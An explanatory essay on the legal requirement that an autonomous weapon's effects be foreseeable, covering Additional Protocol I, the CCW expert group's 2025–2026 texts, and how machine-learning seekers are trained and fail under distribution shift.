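# Machine-learning failures and the legal requirement that a weapon's effects be foreseeable

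## What the law asks about a weapon's effects, and how a learned weapon is made

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It protects civilians, the wounded and prisoners, and restricts which weapons armies may use and how. Much of it requires foresight. Before an attack, the commander has to judge what the attack will hit and how much harm it will do to people who are not its target. Before a government puts a new weapon into service, its lawyers have to determine whether soldiers could use it lawfully at all.

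The effects of a shell or a bomb are fairly easy to foresee, because gunners have firing tables and know roughly how far rounds scatter around the aiming point. An autonomous weapon's effects are harder to foresee because, once someone activates it, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

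Some autonomous weapons follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. In a learned weapon, a model trained on data or by trial and error helps to identify, select or engage targets, or to manoeuvre. Machine-learning researchers have described several ways in which such models pass their tests and then fail in use. Whether a government's reviewer or a commander could have foreseen those failures depends partly on what the law requires of them and partly on how engineers build and test the model.

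### The treaty articles

The central text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. Four of its provisions matter most here.

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal review. Each state conducts its own, no international body checks the result, and few states publish theirs. On the usual reading, reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use and do not have to anticipate every possible abuse.

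Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, which come in three forms:

- an attack that nobody directs at a specific military objective;
- an attack with a weapon that nobody *could* direct at one (the V-2 rocket, which could hit London but not a chosen factory in London, is the stock example);
- an attack with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, such as a contagious disease.

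The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander forecasts both the harm and the advantage before the attack.

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding, or at least minimizing, civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, which is hard to do with a weapon that nobody can call back after launch.

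More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, including China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not parties either. Customary international law binds these states instead. It consists of the unwritten rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. Most governments, including the United States, and most lawyers regard distinction (the duty to tell military targets from civilians), proportionality, precautions and the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law, though states disagree on the details.

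Lawyers disagree about whether a state outside the Protocol has a legal duty to review a weapon before fielding it. The United States, which is outside the Protocol, has required these reviews since 1974 under its own defence policy. American reviewers therefore have to answer much the same question as British reviewers, who are bound by the treaty.

### Where the demand for foresight comes from

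None of these four provisions contains the word "predictable", probably because they date from the mid-1970s. The diplomats who drafted them were writing rules for people, and apart from mines and a few similar devices, the weapons of the time did not select their own targets, so nobody needed a separate rule on whether a weapon's behavior was predictable.

Lawyers infer the requirement that a weapon's effects be foreseeable from what a person must know to obey the written rules. The proportionality rule, for example, requires a commander to compare expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage. A commander who has no idea what the weapon will do cannot estimate that harm and so cannot make the comparison. The Protocol does not allow the commander to attack without it.

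The ban on weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit also requires those effects to be foreseeable. An attacker limits effects by choosing where and when to strike and how large a warhead to use, and these choices work only if the attacker knows roughly how the effects depend on them. Article 57 adds a comparison between weapons, and nobody can pick the less harmful of two munitions without a forecast for each. Legal review also depends on foreseeability, because reviewers must judge uses that have not happened yet.

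So much for whether the duty exists. How *much* foresight it calls for is another matter, and here the derivation gives out. "Expected" is a word that leaves room for probability. Bombs have always gone astray now and then, and no one has argued that this makes bombing unlawful. Nor does the argument show that anyone must predict the weapon's behaviour in detail. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon into an empty stretch of desert where the only objects are enemy tanks. She may have no idea which tank it will hit, and yet know the effects very well. What the articles require people to foresee is effects, and predicting a machine's actions matters so far as the effects depend on them. (What follows in law when a failure surprises everybody is a further question, with its own standards.)

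### The expert group's text

States have spent more than a decade trying to write this requirement down within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The work fell to a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so any one state can block a sentence.

The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contained two prohibitions. The first covered systems that are unlawful in all circumstances, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate. The second barred the use of a system if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". A reviewer can settle the first question once for a given design, but the commander has to consider the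 second for each attack because the answer depends on the circumstances.

Both remained in the draft final report circulated on 7 July 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of IHL, described that draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 32 now barred use where effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate. Paragraphs 38 and 39 also called for testing in realistic and varied environments, and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable". In the ICRC's view, paragraphs 32 and 39(c) together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

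That description is fair, with one exception. "Limited" comes from Article 51(4), but the Protocol uses "anticipated" for the military advantage and describes civilian harm as what an attack "may be expected" to cause. Paragraph 32 therefore includes the conclusion of the derivation above as part of the rule. A state that regards the paragraph as only restating existing law has also accepted that derivation.

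UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two later versions of the July draft, a revision of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It also narrowed the legal framework from international law as a whole to IHL. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes that weakened the text. A week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute.

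A softer requirement replaced the missing words, or at least appears near where they were. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report to the committee preparing the next review conference. In the machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes risk-mitigation measures based on a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The requirement covers people's understanding of the effects and sets no standard for the machine's behaviour. A government could meet it with a weapon whose individual actions nobody can predict, as long as someone understands what effects the weapon tends to have.

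It is less clear what happened to paragraph 32. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate listed a paragraph 32 among those "expressed as must" hours before the adoption, so the draft still had a mandatory paragraph with that number. Human Rights Watch says the final text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But neither the delegate nor Human Rights Watch quotes the paragraph as adopted, and the chair did not quote it either. Much else changed in the last week, so the July wording is reliable evidence of what the group was considering, but not of what it agreed.

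The loss of the word "predictability" probably matters less than it seems. *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, reproduces an abstract by Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland. Liivoja notes that the group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it, and that national policies on military AI mostly avoid the term. There are competing ideas of what predictability is, so a rule based on the word would have moved that disagreement into the interpretation of the rule. The Protocol and the customary rules are unchanged, but an explicit link from them to properties that an engineer could test for is gone.

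The final report did settle on a description of the weapons. Paragraph 25 covers any set of weapons and other technical components, "operating together", that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points to a difficulty for legal review. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In a network of sensors and launchers, the nodes that detect a target, validate it and fire may change from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That would make the weapon's effects hard to predict. Read literally, the description might also require a state to review sensors and software that are not weapons.

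### November 2026, and who wants new rules

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations on a treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough.

The conference gave a group of governmental experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that the parties chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". As of that decision, no treaty rule deals specifically with the foreseeability of autonomous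 weapons' effects, and none is likely before late 2028.

The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding instrument that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. In its August working paper, it proposed limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars, because their status is easier to foresee. A bus that carries soldiers today may carry schoolchildren tomorrow, and a weapon already programmed to hit it cannot account for the change. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between the decision and the strike.

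Russia, by contrast, told the preparatory committee in September that IHL applies fully to weapons using artificial intelligence and that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate added that these weapons could reduce harm and that states should choose their own forms of human control. According to RTS, the United States also opposed a legally binding agreement in November. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I and the United States is not, so membership of the treaty explains little about which states want new rules.

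Türkiye's position is the most lawyerly of the four. Its delegate joined the consensus in September on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state already has those obligations. For a state outside the Protocol, this limit also covers the passage on legal reviews. Türkiye also said that the text's references to human control and judgement create no new standard, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

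If existing law is sufficient, the requirement that an attacker be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects rests entirely on Articles 36, 51 and 57 and their customary counterparts. Opponents of new rules do not always spell this out. Russia and Türkiye both insist that those rules apply in full, to the extent that they bind each state. However the dispute in Geneva ends, every army that wants such weapons will still have to work out what anyone can know in advance about the effects of a machine that engineers trained rather than programmed.

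### How engineers make a learned seeker

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a camera and a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In the example used here, the crew launch one towards a rectangle of ten kilometres by five and set it to search for armoured vehicles for thirty minutes. The crew choose the rectangle, the search time and the class of target, but the vehicle itself is selected by the *seeker*, the component that processes the camera's images and determines whether an object in view is an armoured vehicle. The munition and the figures below are invented, but the design is not unusual.

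The weapon would fall under paragraph 25. Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair explained on the record that it read the paragraph as distinguishing a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves from a category of targets within which the system determines what to engage. Weapons of the second kind remain within the paragraph's characterization. "Armoured vehicles in this rectangle" is such a category. It is legally favourable because tanks are military by nature, but not every armoured vehicle is a lawful target, since some are ambulances and some have crews who are surrendering.

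To build the seeker, engineers start with *training data*. They gather, say, 100,000 aerial images, and people label each one as showing an armoured vehicle or something else, such as a lorry, tractor, bus or shed. The labels record what kind of object is in the picture, not whether it is a military objective under the law. Any legal judgement has to be made earlier, when somebody decides which labels to use, or later, when somebody decides where to send the weapon.

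The *model* is a mathematical function with a few million adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an image as a grid of 128 by 128 brightness values and produces a score between 0 and 1, which engineers treat as the probability that the object is an armoured vehicle. The parameters start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the score is badly wrong. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a picture of a tank, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program calculates the average loss over a batch of images, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce it, changes all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats this many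 thousands of times.

Engineers build a learned seeker without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. They can describe the training procedure exactly and print out every parameter, but they can't tell from the printout which features of an image raise the score. A hand-written seeker follows a rule that a reviewer could read and argue with, such as "hot object, six to eight metres long, moving slower than 60 km/h".

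A low loss on the training images proves little, because a large enough model can more or less memorize them. So before training, the engineers set some images aside. They might train on 80,000, use another 10,000 to adjust the design along the way, and keep the last 10,000 as the *held-out test*, which nobody uses until the end. Good performance on images not used in training is called *generalization*, and the held-out score is the usual evidence for it.

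One of the things to adjust along the way is the threshold, the score above which the munition attacks. A high threshold means more missed tanks, and a low one more false alarms. Say the engineers settle on a threshold at which, in the held-out test, the seeker recognizes 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes one in a thousand other objects for one. That sounds excellent. Now apply it to two rectangles, counting each object once:

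| | Armoured vehicles present | Other objects present | Correct detections expected | False detections expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 10 | 2,000 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Edge of a town | 1 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 5 |

With the same seeker and the same test score, roughly five in six detections are right at the front line, but only one in six at the edge of the town. A commander needs to know this share to judge proportionality, but it depends on what is in the area, which no one in the laboratory could know. That is a good reason for the law to place duties on the commander as well as on the reviewer.

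And this arithmetic is the optimistic version. It takes for granted that the error rates from the test still hold in both rectangles. In symbols, write D for the process that produced the images: the places, seasons, cameras and vehicles, in whatever proportions they occurred. The quantity that engineers want is the average error over everything D could produce,

error(D) = the probability that the model is wrong on an image drawn at random from D.

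If the test images are random draws from D, the fraction that the model gets wrong is a fair estimate of error(D), and the estimate improves as the test grows. But the weapon will meet images from some other process, D′, such as a particular valley in a particular month, with an enemy trying to hide. The estimate is guaranteed to be fair for D′ only if D′ and D are the same, an assumption usually stated as training, test and use being *drawn alike*. Engineers often produce the held-out test by shuffling one collection of images and splitting it, which makes the training and test images alike but does not make either more like the images the weapon will meet.

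Once engineers have frozen the parameters after training, the seeker generally gives the same image the same score every time. But nobody knows the score for every possible image. A grid of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 levels of brightness allows more than 10 to the power of 39,000 different images, and the test sampled 10,000. People infer the seeker's scores for the rest from that sample, and the inference is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

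### Reward and policy

Labelled images are suitable for training when each picture has a right answer. Turns in the search pattern can't be labelled this way, because whether a turn was a good idea may only become clear minutes later. For problems like this, engineers often use *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error.

The thing that they train is a *policy*, a function from what the aircraft's instruments report at a given moment (position, fuel, wind, the latest seeker scores) to an action such as a turn, a climb or a dive. The engineers also write a *reward*, a rule that hands out points. For the munition it might be 10 points for holding an armoured vehicle in view long enough for a confident detection, minus 0.01 for each second of flight, and minus 100 for leaving the rectangle. The policy then flies hundreds of thousands of sorties in a simulator. After each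 batch the training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that the sequences of actions which earned more points become more likely. What it pushes upwards is the expected total reward,

J = the average over simulated flights of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the points earned at successive moments, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early points count for a little more than late ones.

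The reward is the training program's only information about the crew's purpose. If the engineers forget to deduct points for flying low over a village, J does not penalize it. The results may not reveal the omission, because the policy is scored with the same reward. The simulator takes the place of the image collection. Its terrain, its weather and the habits of its simulated enemy make up D for this problem, and a policy that performs well there has been shown to perform well only under those conditions. A reviewer can ask about the seeker's test score and inspect its collection of images; for the flight policy, the matching questions are whether the points reflected what a crew would want and how closely the simulated rectangle resembles the one on the map.

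## Predicting what a weapon does and predicting what it causes

Before launch, a legal adviser could ask the crew of the loitering munition which vehicle it will hit, at what minute and from which direction. Their answer would be an *action prediction*, a forecast of what the system will do. She could also ask how much harm and damage the attack will probably cause, and to whom. That answer would be an *outcome prediction*, which can cover one attack or give a distribution over many. A crew may be able to answer one question but not the other.

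Writers on autonomous weapons tend to use "predictability" for both what a weapon does and what it causes. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, defines a weapon as predictable if, within its task limits, it behaves as anticipated and produces the intended result. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", which covers only the system's actions.

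Holland Michel (2020) argues in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, that every autonomous system is somewhat unpredictable in operation, even if it never fails and people can reasonably anticipate the outcomes of its actions. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The people who launch it can't say which way it will turn because they don't know what it will meet inside, but they know fairly well that it will produce a map.

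### Reliability and understandability

Reliability is how often a system does its job under stated conditions. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the military ethicist Nathan Wood points out that even a rifle has no single reliability score. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often in the hands of a marine who keeps the sand out. Wood concludes that people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user. He also argues that nobody can call a weapon reliable without being able to predict it.

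A reliability figure still leaves out what happens when the weapon fails. A dud that drops into a field and a munition that dives on a bus each count as one failure, but the adviser's judgment depends almost entirely on which of them occurs.

Understandability concerns *why* a system does what it does. Holland Michel treats it as a requirement separate from predictability, so a system should do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Wood gives the example of a combat assault dog, whose handler cannot know its mind but can still rely on its behavior.

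If the legal requirement concerns a weapon's effects, an explanation of its decisions is useful mainly as evidence. An engineer who knows that a seeker responds to hot engines can warn the crew about burning lorries. Even without that explanation, the engineer can have a good record of what the seeker hits. This matters in law because a lawyer may mistake an unexplained decision for an indiscriminate one. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with the question of whether an AI process whose outcome nobody can explain can count as discriminating.

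### Type, rate and instance

People can foresee a failure in three degrees of detail. They foresee it *by type* when they know this kind of failure can occur, *by rate* when they know how often it occurs, and *by instance* when they know it will occur in a particular attack.

A good deal of alarm about autonomous weapons comes from confusing predictions about a type of system with predictions about a particular failure. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel 2021), a later UNIDIR study of data problems, describes failures of autonomous systems as inevitable and yet impossible to anticipate. Both can be true because people can know that a type of system will sometimes fail without knowing when. Likewise, gunners know that some artillery rounds will go astray, but they cannot predict which ones, and no one expects them to.

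In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" and said this made the systems unique among complex weapons. Of the three adjectives, "wide" best distinguishes a machine-learning weapon from a howitzer. A drone crew may also lack a measured failure rate, which a howitzer's gunner has.

Knowing in advance which shots would go wrong would change the legal question. A commander who fired a round knowing it would land on a clinic could hardly call it a stray shot. The rules on expected harm exist for people who know what kinds of failure a weapon has and how often they occur.

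### A shell and a seeker with the same error rate

Gunners describe the scatter of a weapon by its *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point that contains half the rounds. Take a shell with a CEP of 100 metres. If its errors in range and its errors to the side are independent, follow the usual bell curve and are equally large on average, the chance of landing more than r metres from the aim point is

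P(miss > r) = 0.5^((r / CEP)²).

At 100 metres this gives a chance of one half. At 200 metres the exponent is 4, and 0.5 to the power 4 is about 6 per cent. At 300 metres the exponent is 9 and the chance is 1 in 512, or about 0.2 per cent. At 400 metres it is 1 in 65,536.

The chance of a miss falls so fast with distance that even the large misses land at similar distances from the aim point. Of the few shells that land more than 300 metres out, half land within about 316 metres. Real artillery is less regular, since a crew may enter the wrong coordinates or a fin may break. Still, a commander who knows what stands within 400 metres of the aim point, an area of half a square kilometre, knows about nearly everything that ordinary scatter can reach.

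A munition with a far better seeker than the one in the earlier table might hit something other than an armoured vehicle in only one attack in 512. By that measure it equals the shell, but its search area is the rectangle of ten kilometres by five, a hundred times as large as the circle, and a wrong strike may fall anywhere in it. A stray shell also often hits bare ground, whereas a seeker that makes a mistake chooses an object and hits it accurately.

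The harm also depends on *which* objects the seeker confuses with tanks. In one example, the rectangle contains 5,000 other objects, as at the edge of the town, with 10,000 people in or beside them, and a hit kills everyone at the object it strikes.

| Where the wrong strikes fall | People at the object, on average | Expected civilian deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 5,000 objects | 2 | about 0.004 |
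| Only on buses carrying 40 people | 40 | about 0.08 |

The error rate is the same in both rows, but the expected harm differs by a factor of twenty. A commander who knows only the error rate can't tell which row applies. For the shell, she could work out the expected harm from a map and a firing table, because the scatter doesn't depend on what is on the ground. For the seeker, she needs to know what is in the whole rectangle and how the seeker's mistakes are distributed over those things.

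The difference between a shell and a machine-learning seeker grows with repeated use. One shell going astray doesn't make the next more likely to, but a seeker that is no longer being trained repeats its mistakes. If one munition has dived on a certain model of bus, a second one over the same road in the same light will probably do so as well.

### Surprising actions, bounded harm, and the reverse

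Suppose an army arms Holland Michel's tunnel drone. The tunnels run under a front line, only enemy soldiers use them, and the army has sealed the exits. The drone carries a charge that can kill the people in one chamber but cannot bring down the roof. It learned to fly by trial and error, and its turns surprise even its designers, as some manoeuvres by machine-learning pilots in air combat have done. The crew cannot predict where the drone will be in ten seconds, but they know it will harm nobody outside the tunnels.

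The walls, the battery and the size of the charge set those limits, regardless of the policy. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue more generally that a system's hardware and software restrict what it can do, so its unpredictability is always bounded. They allow that a highly unpredictable weapon with a negligible impact might be acceptable under certain conditions.

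However, some of the soldiers in the tunnels may be wounded or may have surrendered, and the law protects them from attack. "No harm outside the tunnels" is a good outcome prediction for civilians, but it doesn't cover these soldiers. An outcome prediction has to distinguish between people wherever the law does. Foreseeing whether the drone will kill soldiers who have surrendered requires knowing how it behaves when it meets one.

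The reverse case would be a canister, fitted with a clock and a valve, that opens at a fixed place at six in the morning and releases a contagious disease. Its actions can be predicted to the second, but even with that knowledge no one could say whom the disease will reach after a week.

Real weapons lie between these two. Wood discusses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar stations and generally lock onto the strongest radio source within their field of search. They usually can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If both are transmitting in the area, a missile may destroy an airport's radar while following its rule exactly. Wood writes that the missiles "predictably misbehave", and he blames users who launch them in places where they should not. Unlike the canister's user, the missile's user can avoid the problem by firing it somewhere else.

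### The argument that predicting outcomes is enough

The case for outcome prediction can start from Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He does not divide the matter into actions and outcomes, but his argument fits into these steps:

1. The law's duties fall on people who attack. A weapon only carries out a process that somebody started, so a weapon as such cannot comply with the rule of distinction or break it.
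2. At the moment of launch, the attacker has to comply with the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality. Others may judge her only on the information reasonably available to her at the time.
3. She can meet each of these duties with a forecast of effects in this place and at this hour. None of them calls for a forecast of every step that the machine will take.
4. For some missions, people can forecast the effects of an autonomous weapon well enough even though its behaviour remains partly uncertain, because they choose its area, its running time, its target type and its warhead.
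5. So for those missions outcome prediction is sufficient, and the open question each time is whether the weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

Wood tests this on an invented case. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen office workers next door. He stipulates that the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone is known to mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five of the civilians.

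No one can predict which cleaner the drone will shoot, but the attacker knows what kind of mistake it makes and roughly how often, and Wood considers this enough. He also argues that because the drone is expected to do less harm than the bomb, dropping the bomb would be illegal unless the army had a reason to do so, such as needing to save the drone for another mission.

Critics of the second step will argue that a bomb kills the cleaner because she is near the target, while the drone picks her out and shoots her, which makes her the object of the attack. Wood answers that in both cases the attacker has the same target, the command centre, and the same intention. He adds that if the fault is that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, a bomb is worse at it.

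That answer is strong on intention but weaker on the duty to verify targets. With the bomb, a person checked the building, and nobody claimed to have checked the individuals. The drone does check individuals, but it does so badly, and its owner knows about the flaw. Comparing death tolls doesn't settle the legal question of whether a known flaw in that check counts as incidental harm or as a failure to verify.

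The example also makes the fourth step easier than it would be on most battlefields. It supplies the forecast of three to five deaths, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The forecast could be badly wrong without changing Wood's verdict, because the building holds at most ten civilians and the bomb kills them all, so the drone cannot do worse than the bomb as long as it stays inside. If it goes next door, where a few dozen people work, it could exceed the limit of twenty. The verdict therefore depends on predicting that the drone will stay in the building, which is an action prediction.

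On the better reading, the law therefore requires people to predict only a weapon's effects, but they can rarely do that without also predicting its actions. Where walls or distance limit the harm, they need to know very little about the machine. Otherwise, they have to estimate the effects from what the machine hits and how often. This means predicting the rate of its actions, but the law does not require them to predict each one.

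### The argument from due care

Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute and Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reach a much stricter conclusion. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon adapts to its surroundings while it operates.
2. The possible combinations of system, terrain, weather and enemy are so numerous that no one can work through everything it may do. Some of the surprises will be correct functioning and not malfunctions.
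3. Anyone who uses lethal force owes the people at the other end a minimum of care. At the least, a person who understood what the force might do, and could have chosen otherwise, must answer for their deaths.
4. No one can meet that standard for an act that nobody could have foreseen. To accept responsibility in advance for whatever happens is to gamble.
5. People may take that gamble with a non-lethal system, but they may not take it with a lethal one.

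In a note, Wood replies that he reads Blanchard and Taddeo as confining the term "autonomous weapons system" to weapons that learn or otherwise become unpredictable to their users, which leaves out a large class of older and simpler machines. Their definition does leave out an anti-radiation missile, but it less clearly leaves out the loitering munition. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) requires at minimum that a system can change its own internal states to achieve a goal, and says that it *may* also be able to change its own rules. A munition with frozen parameters that keeps track of which fields it has already searched would seem to meet that minimum.

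The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning in service. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* contrasts them with the M777 howitzer, since a soldier trained on one M777 can operate any other. Two copies of a learning weapon that have had different experiences may no longer behave alike, so knowledge of one is a poor basis for predicting the other. A legal review of the design may therefore not describe the copy a crew takes into battle.

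The conclusion does not follow from the second premise, because people may be able to foresee the harm a system will cause even if nobody can list its possible actions. The armed drone in the sealed tunnels has more possible flights than anyone could list, but the civilians above it are safe. A shell could land at countless points, but gunners can use a probability curve to estimate where it is likely to land. Taddeo and Blanchard would have a stronger argument if they said that a forecast for a learned system rests on a sample of its past behaviour, whereas the gunner's curve rests on physics and long records, and that users may not know when the sample no longer predicts the system's behaviour well.

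Their premises about care are also moral, and moral responsibility is not the same as a legal duty. The nearest legal text, the opening of Article 57, requires "constant care" to spare civilians, but it has never prevented armies from using weapons that sometimes miss.

Both have since taken a more graded view. Taddeo co-wrote a risk-based proposal with Blanchard and others that treats predictability as a spectrum and as one risk factor among several. Under that proposal, a weapon could be acceptable or not depending on how likely and how severe the harm is. How much risk is too much is a separate problem. This view is much closer to Wood's than the argument from due care was.

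### When the harm goes to plan

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks prepared for a panel at an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, Kate Conroy (2024) argued that a focus on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. She added that what counts as predictable enough probably varies with the decision maker and the military objective. She also contended that people carefully planned and carried out some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current conflicts, using limited AI that did exactly what they asked.

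A predictable weapon in the hands of someone who wants to kill civilians will predictably kill civilians. Requiring a weapon's effects to be foreseeable will not stop a person who foresees the harm and accepts it. The bans on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm apply to that person. However, the rule on excessive harm depends on what the attacker expected. If a system did exactly as its users asked, they cannot claim that it surprised them. An unpredictable weapon lets attackers make that claim, even if they expected the harm.

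Her examples also concern systems with a person in the loop, so they are evidence about where some of the worst harm comes from now, but much weaker evidence about weapons that pick targets with no one approving the strike. Conroy herself says that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for deploying it, and she warns that systems fed by machine learning can be very unreliable. Her objection is strongest as a point about priorities, because governments that spend years defining predictability may neglect the people who choose the targets.

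## Distribution shift: when the battlefield differs from the training data

The engineers measured the seeker's error rates on images from one process, D, but the munition will search a valley where the images come from another, D′. This difference is called *distribution shift*. The engineers cannot tell from the test score whether a shift will hardly affect the model or ruin it, because they measured the score only on images from D.

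### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an image of a vehicle and y its correct label, military or civilian. The probability of meeting a given image with a given label splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

p(x) is how often each image appears, and p(y | x) is the chance that the vehicle in a given image is military. p(y) is the share of military vehicles in traffic, and p(x | y) describes how the vehicles in each class look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

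*Covariate shift* changes p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. It is usually caused by a change of season or sensor. Snow changes the background of an image, and a new camera renders the same tank with different contrast, but the correct label is still "tank". Infrared seekers are very vulnerable to this shift. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on thermal target recognition, lists weather, time of day, sensor calibration and viewing angle among the factors that change an infrared image.

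In *label shift*, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the vehicles in each class look the same. A road may carry mostly army lorries during an offensive and mostly farm traffic a month later.

*Concept shift* is a change in p(y | x) while the images stay the same. Suppose only the army drove a certain type of lorry when the engineers collected their data, but farmers have since bought hundreds of them second-hand. The same picture of that lorry may now show a civilian vehicle.

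Carol Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts flaws in training data among the main sources of error in military AI. In one example, which is mostly label shift, experienced soldiers search the villages with the worst guerrilla problem first and label many everyday objects there as suspect. A model trained on their labels then treats a quiet village as a guerrilla base, and tired soldiers act on its output. Kuntz also imagines an enemy who starts moving troops in civilian lorries and school buses. This is concept shift in the opposite direction from the farmers' lorries, which lead a seeker to attack civilians. The school buses lead it to miss soldiers, or lead engineers to retrain it to attack school buses.

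With the munition described earlier, concept shift can happen outside the model. Its training labels recorded "armoured vehicle", so the seeker still classifies a captured vehicle correctly, but the crew's inference from "armoured" to "enemy" is wrong. Kuntz asks how useful a detector of Russian tanks would be on a battlefield where both sides drive them.

### The same seeker on a test range and on a road

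In the earlier table, the front line and the edge of the town differed by label shift. Test conditions can differ from real use in the same way. A seeker might detect 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian ones. Half the vehicles on the test range are military, compared with 2 per cent on a road behind the front.

| For every 1,000 vehicles | Military | Civilian | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share correct |
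|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 500 | 500 | 475 | 10 | about 98% |
| Road | 20 | 980 | 19 | 19.6 | about 49% |

If π is the share of military vehicles, t the detection rate and f the rate of false flags, the share of correct selections is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The range has one civilian vehicle for each military one, while the road has 49. For 98 per cent of flagged vehicles to be military on the road, as on the range, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags 49-fold, from one civilian vehicle in 50 to about one in 2,450.

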